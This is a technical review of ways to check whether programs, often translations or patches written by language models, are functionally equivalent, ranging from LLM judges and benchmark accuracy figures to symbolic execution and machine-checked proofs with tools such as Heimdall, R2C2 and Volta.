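Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built the CETBench benchmark to test small code changes systematically. They start with two Python contest solutions and make one to five random edits. Each kind of edit has a harmless version and a harmful one. For example, negating the condition of an "if" statement and swapping its two branches is harmless, but negating the condition without swapping the branches is harmful. They ran the edited programs on the contest's tests to confirm the effect of the edits.

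| Starting pair and edits | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical programs, harmful edits | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Identical programs, harmless edits | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Different correct solutions, harmful edits | 77.4% | 78.4% | 92.6% |
| Different correct solutions, harmless edits | 71.8% | 70.7% | 54.8% |

The newer GPT-5.1 detects harmful edits far more often than GPT-4o, but it also rejects almost half of the pairs that solve the same problem in different ways. This tendency inflates its score in the third row, because a model that rejects unfamiliar pairs will be right whenever they are inequivalent. When Oza and colleagues read models' explanations for such pairs, they often found that the model had correctly answered "no" for the wrong reason. These explanations cited the difference in algorithm and missed the edit that had broken the program.

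Some of the rejections may be reasonable. CETBench leaves the problem description out of the prompt, so the model is not told which inputs the contest excludes.

Smaller models can be biased the other way. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98% of equivalent pairs but also at least 93% of inequivalent ones. Its accuracy on a balanced benchmark is therefore near 50%, about what guessing would give. OpenAI's o4-mini did much better, but its verdicts on the same pair could change between runs, and it accepted more wrong programs as the problems got harder.

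More recent models are very accurate on short pairs but less accurate on longer ones. *CodeWalk* (2026) joins several pairs of code fragments into one longer pair, which is equivalent only if all its parts are. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% with one fragment to 72.3% with ten, and Kimi-K3's fell from 95.3% to 73.3%. With ten fragments, both models still recognised nearly all the inequivalent pairs but accepted only about half of the equivalent ones, down from more than 97% with one. A 3% chance of a false alarm on each fragment would, by itself, lower the acceptance rate only to about 74%.

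### Turning a model's prediction into a test

Kachroo and colleagues use a model to propose counterexamples and then run them. Their agent, FEAgent, first builds a graph of each program's calls, branches and data flow, and uses it to choose inputs that should make the two programs behave differently. Two copies of the model then each predict the result for one program without seeing the other, so they cannot adjust their predictions to match. Fixed rules compare the predictions and return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

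Kachroo and colleagues ran FEAgent with Claude Opus 4.6 on EquiBench's 1,200 Python pairs, and its verdict differed from the benchmark's label on 230. By executing the programs, they found that 216 of these pairs, all labelled equivalent, return different results on at least one input. In one pair, two contest solutions add up the first n decimal digits of a fraction. For 10/3 and n = 16, one does exact long division and returns 48, while the other converts a rounded decimal number to text, which ends in a 5, and returns 50.

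EquiBench takes these labels from contest sites, which accept a solution if it passes their tests. Li and colleagues had warned that such tests might miss errors, and more than half of the supposedly equivalent pairs with different algorithms have a counterexample. Such a high rate suggests that a few of the inputs may break the contests' own rules, although the procedure checks for this. If the labels are wrong this often, a perfect judge would score only about 72% on the pairs of different solutions, and o3-mini's 84.2% must include many cases in which it agreed with a wrong label, provided that both versions of the benchmark contain the same pairs. CETBench and the dataset of Sun and colleagues also rely on contest tests, so their accuracy figures may have the same problem.

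Kachroo and colleagues then checked 331 patches that an agent running GPT-OSS-120B had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. All passed the projects' tests. FEAgent flagged 109 as different from the reference patch, and execution confirmed 94 of these, or 28% of the 331. In one case, both versions return nothing, but the reference clears a cache for every database and the generated patch clears it only for the default one. A difference from the reference does not prove that a patch is wrong, since the bug report may allow either behaviour.

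These are good results for a tool that finds suspicious cases, but they do not show how often an "equivalent" verdict is right, because Kachroo and colleagues executed only the pairs that FEAgent had flagged.

### Structured reasoning about patches

Ugare and Chandra also use SWE-bench Verified but ask an easier question. They call two patches equivalent "modulo tests" if the project's tests give the same results for both. The model can explore the project's files and read the tests but cannot run them. In the structured version of the prompt, it must state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test through the code, and give a counterexample if it decides the patches differ.

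Two patches for Django, a web framework, show why tracing helps. Both are meant to print a year as two digits. One calls `format`, which looks like Python's built-in function, and with an ordinary prompt, the model judged the patches equivalent. With the structured prompt, the model looked up the name and found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes.

On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the structured prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took almost three times as many steps. Most of the improvement was on equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On inequivalent pairs it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the model still missed about one real difference in six. It sometimes failed to follow every path and sometimes overlooked what a test checked.

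In a second experiment, Ugare and Chandra compared 200 patches, half of them correct, with the reference fix. Opus 4.5 judged 93.0% of the patches correctly and Sonnet 4.5 judged 91.5% correctly. Opus scored 86.0% when asked a single question without access to the project, and text similarity scored 73% with the best threshold. These accuracies may be high enough for a training signal, which can tolerate some noise. They are weaker evidence that a particular patch matches its reference than they appear, because Kachroo and colleagues found that many patches that pass the same tests behave differently outside those tests.

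### Checking the argument as well as the verdict

Having a program check a model's reasoning can also make its judgement more reliable. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether two pieces of code are equivalent, and a model then turns the agent's explanation into simple logical facts, such as which value flows into which variable. A logic engine checks whether equivalence follows from these facts. The agent misjudged 8 of 20 pairs, and the check caught 6 of these errors, but it also rejected 3 of the 12 correct judgements.

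The engine caught one error in which the agent wrongly assumed, from the functions' names, that `has_value()` in one program was the exact opposite of `IsEmpty()` in the other. The engine treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the claim. The same rule makes it reject harmless rewrites. A more basic limit is that the engine does not check the facts against the source code, so a false fact can still support a wrong conclusion.

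Wang and colleagues check the models' claims. They gave five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. When the models explained their answers in ordinary prose, 90.6% of their verdicts were right. Because every pair was equivalent, this figure measures only how often the models avoided false alarms. When the models had to write a proof in a fixed format, with a claim for each part of the programs, the checker accepted only 56.4% of the proofs.

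In the Mandelbrot example, Opus 5.5 reached the correct verdict with a wrong argument. It wrote that x and y have the same values in both programs whenever the outer loop begins. This is false because the original resets them at the end of each pixel, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. In one run, (x, y) is (0, 0) at that point in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version. The programs still give the same totals, and in the fixed format Opus replaced the false claim with a correct one.

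When Wang and colleagues returned the checker's error messages to the models, the share of accepted proofs rose to 79.7% overall and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus 5.5. The models were less reliable when they checked claims alone. An SMT solver had refuted 411 claims in their proofs, and the models accepted 27 of these as true.

The lack of feedback from a checker may also explain much of the failure that Lin and Chen report. They asked six models to prove their 200 pairs of programs equivalent in the proof language Lean, in one attempt and without tools. No model proved more than three pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written one program in every pair, proved none. One-line scripts of Lean's standard automated tactics proved 21.

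## Proving equivalence for every execution

Some researchers call two programs equivalent only when a check covers every valid input and every execution, however long. They object that each of the other checks can miss a wrong program. UC-KLEE covered inputs of up to 8 bytes, VERT follows each loop for a fixed number of iterations, and sampled tests cover only the sampled inputs. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on C-to-Rust translation, and one of the wrong translations they found fails only on a string of more than four billion characters.

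There are two main ways to prove equivalence for every execution. If a program has a finite number of paths, symbolic execution can explore them all. If a loop can run any number of times, the proof needs a relation between the two programs that holds at every iteration.

### Symbolic execution that finishes

As King noted, exploring every path of a program amounts to a proof. Most programs have too many paths for this, often infinitely many, but Linux requires eBPF programs to finish. These are small pieces of code that users load into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network packets or record which files are opened. A program that never finished could lock up the machine, so Linux loads one only if a verifier can show that it uses memory safely and ends within a bounded number of steps. Every program that passes therefore has a finite number of paths.

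*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to check C-to-Rust translations written by a language model. Both versions compile to eBPF bytecode, so Heimdall can run them in angr, the symbolic executor that ACCA also uses. Dasu and colleagues first had to extend angr, which could handle only the simplest eBPF programs. Working on bytecode avoids most of the differences between C and Rust source code, such as their integer conversion rules, because compilation has already resolved them.

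Heimdall compares three kinds of result: the return value, which may decide whether the kernel drops a packet; the events the program sends to ordinary software; and the final contents of its maps, which are tables of keys and values that keep data between runs. A map can have billions of possible keys, too many to compare one by one, so Heimdall adds an unknown key q and has the solver Z3 search for a value of q whose lookup gives different answers after the two programs have run. If there is none, the maps are equal.

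Dasu and colleagues illustrate this with a program that counts how often each process reads data. In outline, it does the following:

```
pid = number of the current process
if counters has an entry for pid:  add 1 to it
else:                              insert an entry with the value 1
return 0
```

The program has two paths. After it has run, a lookup of q gives:

```
if q = pid:  old value + 1, if there was an entry; otherwise 1
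if q ≠ pid:  whatever the map gave for q before
```

Suppose a Rust translation inserts 0 instead of 1 for a new process. Z3 will find a counterexample in which the map has no entry for the current process and q is that process's number. The C program then leaves 1 at q, and the Rust program leaves 0. A test that started with the process already in the map would miss this error. If the translation is correct, Z3 shows that no combination of process number, starting map and key can produce a difference.

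The comparison is fair only if both programs run in the same environment. A program gets the time or the current process by calling one of the kernel's helper functions. angr replaces the function's result with an unknown value, and Heimdall uses the same unknown value for both programs.

### What "conditional equivalence" leaves out

Dasu and colleagues call their result conditional equivalence because they assume that every call to a helper function succeeds and that uninitialised memory reads as zero. They need these assumptions because C programs often ignore failed calls or send out uninitialised bytes, and Heimdall's rules forbid both in the Rust version. Without the assumptions, a translation that handled a failed call properly would count as a mismatch.

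Heimdall therefore never compares what the two programs do after a helper fails. It could verify a Rust translation that drops a packet after a failed read, even if the C program would have let that packet through. Helpers do fail in production, as Dasu and colleagues point out when they argue that programs should check for failures. The checker can switch off either assumption, and Dasu and colleagues use this option to look for bugs in the original C programs.

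Heimdall also follows one run at a time. On a real machine, several processors can run the same program at once and update the same counter. One update can overwrite another unless the program uses atomic instructions, which complete each update in a single step. Atomic and ordinary additions give the same result in a single run, so Heimdall counts the atomic instructions in both programs and rejects a translation that has fewer. Dasu and colleagues call this a coarse heuristic. A translation with the right number of atomic instructions in the wrong places could pass.

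### How many programs Heimdall could verify

The evaluation covered 115 programs, including tracing tools, firewalls and filters for detecting intrusions. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the Rust translations, Heimdall verified 109 of them. It partly verified three more, which each contain several functions that the kernel calls separately, but ran out of time or memory on some of those functions. The last three were too large to verify at all.

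The kernel's rule makes the number of paths finite, but it can still be large. A program with 20 independent branches in a row has about a million paths, and Heimdall stops at 50,000.

Dasu and colleagues also measured how often coding agents get such translations right without the checker. Four agents each translated 51 of the programs, working until they believed their Rust version was equivalent. All 204 translations compiled, but Heimdall's checker accepted only 35. When Opus 4.6 could use the checker's counterexamples, 50 of its 51 translations passed. The agents working alone may have done somewhat better than 35 out of 204 suggests, because about a quarter of the equivalence failures across all the experiments were cases where one version kept its data in a global variable and the other kept it in a map, a difference that might not matter to a user.

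In a final test, Dasu and colleagues ran ten verified translations alongside their C originals on a live system, 100 times each, and the recorded events matched every time.

### A loop of any length

Heimdall's method doesn't work if the caller decides how long a loop runs. Kim and colleagues built R2C2 for this case. One of their examples is a function, `has_duplicate`, that reports whether a list of integers contains the same number twice. The C version and the Rust version both copy the list, sort the copy and compare neighbouring elements. In simplified form, the two loops are:

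```
C, with the sorted copy in s          Rust, with the sorted copy in t

i = 1                                 p = 0, k = n
while i < n:                          while k > 1:
    if s[i] = s[i-1]: return true         if t[p] = t[p+1]: return true
    i = i + 1                             p = p + 1, k = k - 1
return false                          return false
```

The C loop counts upwards with an index. The Rust loop moves a two-element window along the list and counts how many elements remain. Symbolic execution could compare the loops for lists of length 5 or 50, but no number of such comparisons would cover every length.

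The proof first has to show that s and t hold the same numbers. Their layouts in memory differ because C keeps the copy in a plain array, while Rust keeps it in a Vec, a record with a pointer to the elements, a length and a capacity. R2C2 therefore describes both as "a list of integers" and each library function by what it does to that list. Each `sort` function keeps the same elements and puts them in ascending order. A list of integers has only one ascending order, so if the copies matched before sorting, they match afterwards. This step would be harder for records sorted by a single field, because two sorting functions could put records with the same value in that field in different orders.

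The next step is to choose an invariant, a statement that is true whenever both loops are about to start an iteration. Here it is:

```
s and t hold the same list,   p = i - 1,   k = n - i + 1
```

The invariant holds at the start, when i = 1, p = 0 and k = n. In any pair of states that satisfies it, k > 1 means n − i + 1 > 1, which is the same as i < n, so either both loops stop and return false or both continue. If they continue, C compares s[i] with s[i−1], and Rust compares t[i−1] with t[i], which are the same two numbers. If these are equal, both functions return true. Otherwise i and p each go up by one and k goes down by one, so the invariant still holds.

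For the list [4, 1, 4], both sorted copies are [1, 4, 4]. In the first iteration, i = 1, p = 0 and k = 3, and both loops compare 1 with 4. In the second iteration, i = 2, p = 1 and k = 2, and both loops compare 4 with 4 and return true.

### From one iteration to all of them

These steps cover one iteration from an arbitrary starting point. The proof extends them to whole runs by coinduction. It assumes that the two loops behave alike from every pair of states that satisfies the invariant, follows one iteration of each loop, and then applies the assumption to the resulting states.

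Coinduction avoids circularity by allowing the proof to use the assumption only after both programs have made progress. If the proof could use it immediately, the same argument would "prove" any two programs equivalent. Requiring progress is enough because if the loops gave different results from some pair of related states, the difference would have to first appear at a particular iteration. But every iteration either ends both loops with the same answer or leads to another related pair, so no such iteration exists.

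Ordinary induction would also work for `has_duplicate`, because the loop always ends after at most n − 1 iterations. Coinduction doesn't require a limit on the number of iterations, so it also applies to loops that may never end, such as the main loop of a server.

### What R2C2 proved

Refinement requires a single description of what the C and Rust programs do, but the existing formal definitions of the two languages were developed separately. Kim and colleagues get around this by compiling both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the standard Rust compiler and Clang, a widely used C compiler, both produce. They then prove that the Rust program's LLVM IR refines the C program's.

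Kim and colleagues write the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. Most of each proof is the same for all translations, and they proved that part once. For each new pair of programs, one AI agent works out which arguments correspond, and another writes the part that depends on the program, including the invariants. The second agent can't change the theorem it has to prove, and R2C2 rejects any proof that adds an assumption or skips a step. An agent can fail to find a proof, but it can't get a wrong one accepted unless there is a fault in Rocq or in the definitions.

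If the agent decides that no proof exists, it must propose an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both programs on that input to check.

| Outcome for the 519 translations | Number |
|---|---|
| Proved to refine the C program | 486 |
| Counterexample found | 26 |
| No verdict | 7 |

Of the 26 counterexamples, 3 came from real errors in the translation. The other 23 came from the compiler giving a definite meaning to something that the C standard leaves undefined. Four of the seven programs without a verdict use recursive data structures, such as linked lists, which R2C2 does not support yet.

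On the same translations, VERT validated 158 and RustAssure 147, and their verdicts are weaker evidence than R2C2's proofs. R2C2 proved 486, including 214 for which VERT produced no result for reasons such as running out of time or the code failing to compile. The proofs cost about $3 each on average.

Kim and colleagues' agents could revise a proof when Rocq rejected it, and had access to written guidance and ready-made rules for common steps. This help probably explains much of their large advantage over the models in Lin and Chen's experiment, although the studies also used different programs, models and proof languages.

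The programs in this test are short, so Kim and colleagues also tried QOI, an image compression library with 312 lines of C. R2C2 proved its translation correct, including the functions that read and write files. It records each file operation as an event and requires both programs to produce the same events in the same order. A Rust version that read a file in one call where the C version used several would fail the check, even if it read the same data. Kim and colleagues present QOI as a demonstration and don't claim full support for file operations.

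### Thousands of threads and infinite lists

Finite execution and coinduction also extend to other kinds of programs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) applies finite execution to GPU kernels, which are programs that hundreds or thousands of threads run at the same time. A kernel's result can depend on the order in which the threads run, and an error may appear only in very rare orders, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

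The tool, Volta, accepts only kernels whose array sizes, branch outcomes and memory addresses are all known in advance. Many machine learning kernels satisfy this because programmers write them for fixed array sizes. Each thread then runs a fixed sequence of instructions, and only the data values are unknown.

The threads can also run in different orders. Volta runs them symbolically in one order and checks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if this run finds no race and does not get stuck, every other order gives the same result. They checked the central step of this proof in the proof assistant Agda.

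Volta then has a formula for each output of the two kernels and must check whether the formulas are equal. This can be hard for kernels that compute softmax, a function in language models that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The simple version computes e^x for each number and divides by the total. A faster version first subtracts the largest number, M, from all of them. The result is mathematically the same because this divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by e^M. Z3 could not determine whether the formulas were equal for three kernels based on this idea, so Driscoll and colleagues wrote their own procedure, which could.

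Some of the kernels Volta checked were written by AI. One was a convolution kernel that language models had improved over 13 rounds, until it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Volta proved it equivalent to a simple reference, and did the same for three matrix multiplication kernels written by the coding agent Claude Code. It also detected reads beyond the end of an array, which tests had missed because current GPUs tolerate them without an error.

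Volta's guarantee has two limits. First, Volta treats numbers as exact real numbers, so it ignores rounding. Second, a GPU splits a task among many groups of threads, but Driscoll and colleagues compared only the first group in each kernel, assuming the others behave the same way.

Nebula, which Kolesar, Piskac and Hallahan presented in 2022, uses the second idea for Haskell. Haskell computes values only when they are needed, so a program can work with an infinite list. Let `iterate f x` be the list x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, and let `map f` apply f to every element of a list. Then these two expressions give the same list:

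```
map f (iterate f x)
iterate f (f x)
```

Coinduction proves that the two lists are equal. Both start with f(x), and the rest of each is its original expression with f(x) in place of x. Induction on length doesn't work here because the lists are infinite. Nebula searches for coinductive proofs automatically, using symbolic execution to take each step, and also looks for counterexamples.

### What still has to be trusted

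A verdict for every execution is only as good as the software and definitions behind it, the trusted base. Faults there are not just a theoretical worry. Trabish and Itzhaky (2026), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Machine-Checked Safety Proofs*, found one in KLEE. It concerns code as simple as this:

```c
if (x1 != x2)
    gradient = (y1 - y2) / (x1 - x2);
```

The test rules out division by zero. But dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 gives one more than the largest 32-bit integer, and the program crashes. KLEE explored both paths and reported no error because its developers had overlooked this case of signed division. A user would reasonably have concluded that the code was safe. KLEE had been in wide use for more than 15 years by then, and its maintainers confirmed the fault.

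Proving that KLEE itself is correct would be extremely hard, since it consists of thousands of lines of C++ and depends on large libraries. Trabish and Itzhaky instead modified KLEE to write a Rocq proof for each program it analyses. The proof lists every state KLEE reached and shows that none is an error and that KLEE skipped no reachable state. If KLEE makes a mistake, the proof should fail. They tested this on 17 small programs, and Rocq accepted all the proofs. Producing the proofs made KLEE about 10% slower on average, although checking a proof often took longer than the analysis.

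These proofs show that one program is free of certain errors, but the same kind of proof can show that two programs are equivalent. A small program can run the reference and the generated code on the same unknown input and assert that the results are equal. Proving that the assertion never fails proves equivalence. Trabish and Itzhaky's method covers failed assertions, so it should work for functions on integers, but it can't handle arrays or pointers yet.

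The proof also depends on Rocq and the formal description of LLVM IR being correct. When the SMT solver finds that a path is impossible, the proof includes that result as an assumption.

Heimdall has no machine-checked proof of this kind, so its users have to trust angr, the eBPF extension, the models of 56 helper functions, the comparison code and Z3. To test these parts, Dasu and colleagues compared their results for 43 kinds of instruction with those of an independent eBPF interpreter, using 200 random inputs for each kind. They found no errors in their own code but one in the interpreter. They ran ten network programs on 200 packets each, and the results matched those of the Linux kernel. They also made 119 small changes that altered programs' behaviour, and the checker detected all of them.

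This evidence is good, but it comes from testing. By the 3/n rule, 119 detections without a miss give 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than about 2.5% of such changes. Each change altered a single field of one instruction, and a language model's mistakes may be harder to detect. Dasu and colleagues' claim that a translation is "formally verified" is therefore weaker than a proof in Rocq, even though both cover every path.

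R2C2 has a different trusted base, which includes Rocq, the formal description of LLVM IR, the program that converts LLVM IR files into Rocq, and the models of about 100 library functions and built-in operations. If the model of Rust's `sort` were wrong, the proof for `has_duplicate` could be valid but its conclusion false. In effect, the trusted base also includes the person who states the input domain. If they restrict a function to positive integers when real callers also pass zero, the proof is correct but doesn't cover those calls.

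A proof of refinement between LLVM IR programs would fail if the earlier stages of the Rust compiler introduced an error, because the proof concerns the LLVM IR that the compiler actually produced. The machine code is then correct if LLVM translates the IR correctly and Clang translated the original C correctly. But Kim and colleagues compile with special settings that make the two programs easier to compare. For example, they turn off loop unrolling, an optimization that copies the body of a loop several times to make it faster. Someone who builds the released program with other settings gets different LLVM IR, which the proof does not cover, and has to trust the Rust compiler.

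## What limits on time and depth leave unchecked

A proof like those R2C2 produces covers executions of any length. Most other checks stop after a set number of seconds, steps or loop iterations, and people disagree about how much they miss. Those who accept bounded checks cite the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most errors show up on small inputs. Those who ask for proof respond that a stopped search gives no information about the inputs it never reached.

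### Path explosion

Here is a function that counts how many numbers in a list are above 99:

```python
def count_large(values):
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 99:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Each number can lead to either side of the branch, regardless of the others, so every iteration doubles the number of paths. A list of 20 numbers gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 paths. If a symbolic executor needs 10 milliseconds for each, the search takes about 2.9 hours. A list of 30 numbers would take 124 days, and a list of 40 about 350 years. A machine that runs a thousand times faster handles only about ten more numbers in the same time.

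Most of this work is redundant, since a list of 20 numbers has only 21 possible counts. An executor that merges paths, as *Faultless* does, can store the count as a sum of 20 terms, each 0 or 1, and explore one path instead of a million.

*Faultless* also avoids running loops iteration by iteration. It pairs each loop in one function with a loop in the other, and tries to show that both start from the same memory and that any given iteration changes memory in the same way, so the number of iterations doesn't matter. On a dataset of realistic C functions, it finished 90.1% of its checks in under one second and 96.7% in under two. The two functions must have the same arrangement of loops. If one finds the sum and the maximum of a list in a single loop and the other uses two loops, the pairing fails, and *Faultless* reports "unable to show equivalent" even though the functions are equivalent.

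Tools that run loops step by step need a limit on the number of iterations. If a tool follows each loop for at most 14 iterations, a translation that goes wrong only from the 15th element onwards passes the check.

Input size is a separate limit. VERT builds lists no longer than the one in the user's sample call, so it misses any difference that appears only with a longer list, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Even full verification, VERT's strictest stage, covers only lists of up to three elements if the sample list has three.

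### Code that stops a solver

A search can also fail when there are few paths. If a branch requires the hash of the input to equal a particular value, the solver has to find an input that produces that value, which cryptographic hashes are designed to make infeasible. Floating-point conditions are hard because the formula has to describe how each operation rounds. Strings are hard because their length is often unknown, as well as their contents. When a program calls a database or a network service, the executor cannot follow the call unless somebody supplies a model of the service. Concurrency multiplies the paths, since two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders.

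Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, ran CrossHair, the symbolic executor for Python that Cho and colleagues also use, on 5,406 functions from 11 real web applications. On its own, CrossHair could execute only 4.5% of the functions, largely because many depend on a database. When an AI agent wrote a stand-in for each application's database, the share rose to 81%. Even then, CrossHair searched only 3.6% of the functions exhaustively. For 28.6%, it explored at least 25 paths and found no problem.

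Granberry and colleagues searched for violations of conditions that the agent had written for each function, not for differences from a reference. Comparing a function with a reference requires exploring two functions instead of one, so it would probably finish even less often. Their searches still found 221 bugs that the researchers reproduced in the unmodified applications. Most were crashes on unusual inputs, such as empty strings or missing fields. The same language model missed about a third of the bugs when it only read the code. An unfinished search is therefore a good way to find errors, but it is poor evidence that two programs are equivalent.

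In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) tested KLEE on 53 small C programs called logic bombs, which are written to defeat it. Each program hides a branch behind one obstacle, such as a floating-point condition or an unknown memory address, and a tool succeeds if it finds an input that reaches the branch. KLEE succeeded on 17 to 21 of the 53, depending on the version and the solver, with 36 hours allowed for each configuration's experiments.

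If a generated function matched its reference everywhere except behind such a branch, a checker built on KLEE would usually find no difference. Logic bombs are artificial, so the failure rate on them is weak evidence about ordinary code. But Bouras and Mechtaev also ran their own tool on a mathematical library and on programs that read formats such as XML and JSON, and it identified about one fragment that is hard for a solver per 118 executable lines.

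Their tool, Gordian, uses a language model to write helper code for these fragments. For example, a library routine that computes a Bessel function calculates s = sin(x) and c = cos(x), and one branch runs only if s × c is negative and x is at least 2 in absolute value. A version of KLEE made for floating-point numbers could not solve these conditions. Gordian replaces s and c with two unknowns and has the solver find values with a negative product. Suppose the solver returns s = 10 and c = −1, which no x can produce. A function written by the language model then searches for the x whose sine and cosine come closest to those values, and returns about 1.67. That is too small, so Gordian moves to the nearest allowed value, x = 2. The sine and cosine of 2 are about 0.91 and −0.42, so their product is negative and the input reaches the branch.

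Gordian reached 50 of the 53 hidden branches with the best of three language models. On the mathematical library, it covered up to 90% of the lines, compared with 70% for the best version of KLEE. On four programs that read structured input, the figures were 56% and 26%.

Gordian runs every input it finds on the original program, so faulty helper code cannot produce a false counterexample, though it can make the search miss a real one. For programs with linked data structures, the language model proposes a few shapes to try, and the search misses any error that requires a different shape. Gordian extends the reach of a bounded search, but a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists.

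### When the search does not finish

The effect of a limit depends on the verdict a tool gives when it reaches that limit. ACCA counts code as wrong if it has not finished after 100 execution steps. This affected only 16 of the 2,950 cases that Cotroneo and colleagues graded (0.54%), because the snippets were so short. On longer programs, the rule would count some correct code as wrong. For example, a routine that copies a few hundred bytes in a loop would exceed the limit.

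Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning does the opposite and counts a pair as equal if 15 seconds pass without a counterexample. The time limit can therefore make it miss a real difference but not report a false one.

Cho and colleagues checked the verdicts against labels from the benchmarks' hidden tests. Two programs that both pass the tests should be equivalent, and a program that passes should differ from one that fails. The researchers left out pairs in which both programs fail, because two wrong programs may or may not behave alike. The verdicts agreed with the labels 88% of the time on average (90% on HumanEval+ and 87% on LiveCodeBench).

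The 12% of disagreements include errors in both directions, which Cho and colleagues do not report separately. Many of them have little to do with the time limit. On LiveCodeBench, stating the valid range of inputs raised the agreement from 0.721 to 0.866 for ten solutions per problem, because the search no longer stopped at differences on inputs that the problem rules out. It also reduced the total search time by 17.4%. The share of problems for which the method chose a correct solution rose only from 0.646 to 0.647. The method can choose correctly despite many wrong verdicts on single pairs, as long as the largest group of solutions is right. Checking whether one particular program matches its reference depends on the verdict for that pair, so the same errors matter more.

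They got a better idea of the missed differences by examining 8,969 cases in which the model had written at least two correct solutions. In 303 of these (3.4%), the largest group contained a correct program but its representative was wrong, so the search must have grouped programs that the hidden tests can tell apart. The true rate of such mixing is higher, because this count leaves out groups with a correct representative and some wrong members.

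VERT fails a translation when the check times out, which is more cautious but can make the language model rewrite a correct program. The most informative approach is to report an unfinished search as a separate result, as Ramos and Engler did when comparing C library functions. Readers can then decide how much to trust the result.

### How the limits affected 519 translations

Kim and colleagues ran VERT, RustAssure and their own tool, R2C2, on the same 519 C-to-Rust translations, so bounded checks can be compared with proofs. They gave VERT 120 seconds for random testing and another 120 seconds for bounded checking, with at most 14 iterations of each loop. RustAssure had up to 180 minutes per function and used arrays of 100 elements.

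| Tool | Accepted the translation | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |

The two bounded tools gave no result for 44% and 57% of the translations. These figures include compilation and runtime errors as well as timeouts. R2C2 proved most of the translations without a result correct, including 276 of RustAssure's 298, so the bounded tools were usually failing to confirm a correct program.

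Neither tool was found to have accepted a wrong translation, which matters more for this dispute. Of the 158 translations that VERT accepted, R2C2 proved 152 correct and gave no verdict on one. R2C2 reported differences in the other five, but Kim and colleagues traced these to inputs on which the original C program has undefined behaviour, so the translations were not wrong. Of the 147 that RustAssure accepted, R2C2 proved 142 correct, and the other five also differed on inputs with undefined behaviour.

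This is only weak evidence for trusting bounded checks, because the set contained just three wrong translations. VERT accepted about 30% of the translations, and accepting that many at random would have avoided all three wrong ones about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that VERT and RustAssure accepted the five disputed translations only because they never tried extreme values, such as the largest 32-bit integer. A translation with a real error at such a value could have passed too.

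### A string of more than four billion characters

The wrong translation that fails only on a string of 2³² + 3 characters shows what a search limit can hide. The C function reads a string of digits and stores them in an array, starting at position 1. In outline, the two versions are:

```
C                                  Rust

n = length of s, cut to 32 bits    n = length of s, cut to 32 bits
arr = array of n + 1 numbers       arr = array of n + 1 numbers
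for i = 1 to n:                    for each character of s, i = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    arr[i] = digit s[i-1]              arr[i+1] = that digit
```

For the long string, cutting the length to 32 bits leaves n = 3, so the array has positions 0 to 3. The Rust loop doesn't use n and aborts at the fourth character, on the write to position 4.

The fourth iteration is well within VERT's limit of 14, so the obstacle is the size of the input. The difference appears only if the string exceeds 4 gigabytes, and neither bounded tool builds strings anywhere near that long. VERT reported a counterexample for this translation, but it was an invalid input unrelated to the error. RustAssure reported a difference without giving an input. R2C2's proofs cover lists of any length, so very long strings are no harder for it than short ones.

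Whether this error matters depends on which program calls the function. A program that reads numbers typed by a user will never pass it a 4-gigabyte string, so its owner could reasonably exclude such strings from the input domain. That exclusion is harder to justify for a program that reads files from strangers, since an attacker looks for inputs that the programmer thought impossible. The other two wrong translations behave differently from the C program only when the computer runs out of memory, which ordinary testing also doesn't cover.

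### What the checks cost

The main reason to bound checks is to reduce running time. The table lists the published running times and the limits that Kim and colleagues set for VERT and RustAssure. The developers used different computers, so only large differences in running time are meaningful.

| Tool | What it checks | Time or limit | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA | Assembly snippets of 1 to 18 instructions | 0.43 seconds on average for each snippet that it executes symbolically | None |
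| *Faultless* | Single C functions | Under 1 second for 90.1% of checks | None |
| Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning | Ten Python solutions to one problem | 7.8 seconds per problem on HumanEval+, 5.9 on LiveCodeBench | None beyond writing the solutions |
| VERT | C programs of 13 lines on average, with Rust translations | Limit of 120 seconds for each of two stages | None for the check |
| RustAssure | The same programs | Limit of 180 minutes per function | None for the check |
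| R2C2 | The same programs | 23.3 minutes on average | $2.91 on average |
| R2C2 | An image library with 312 lines of C | 12.6 hours for the function that reads files, 7.0 hours for the one that writes them | – |

Some of ACCA's checks take much longer than average. The median was 0.22 seconds, but one check took 24 seconds, even though the generated and reference code each had only three instructions. These were a comparison and two jumps, which take longer to execute symbolically than arithmetic does.

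The times for Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning also understate the total computing time, because several searches run in parallel. The searches add up to about 75 seconds per problem on LiveCodeBench. CodeT, a rival method, took about 94 seconds per problem on a data-centre graphics processor just to write its tests.

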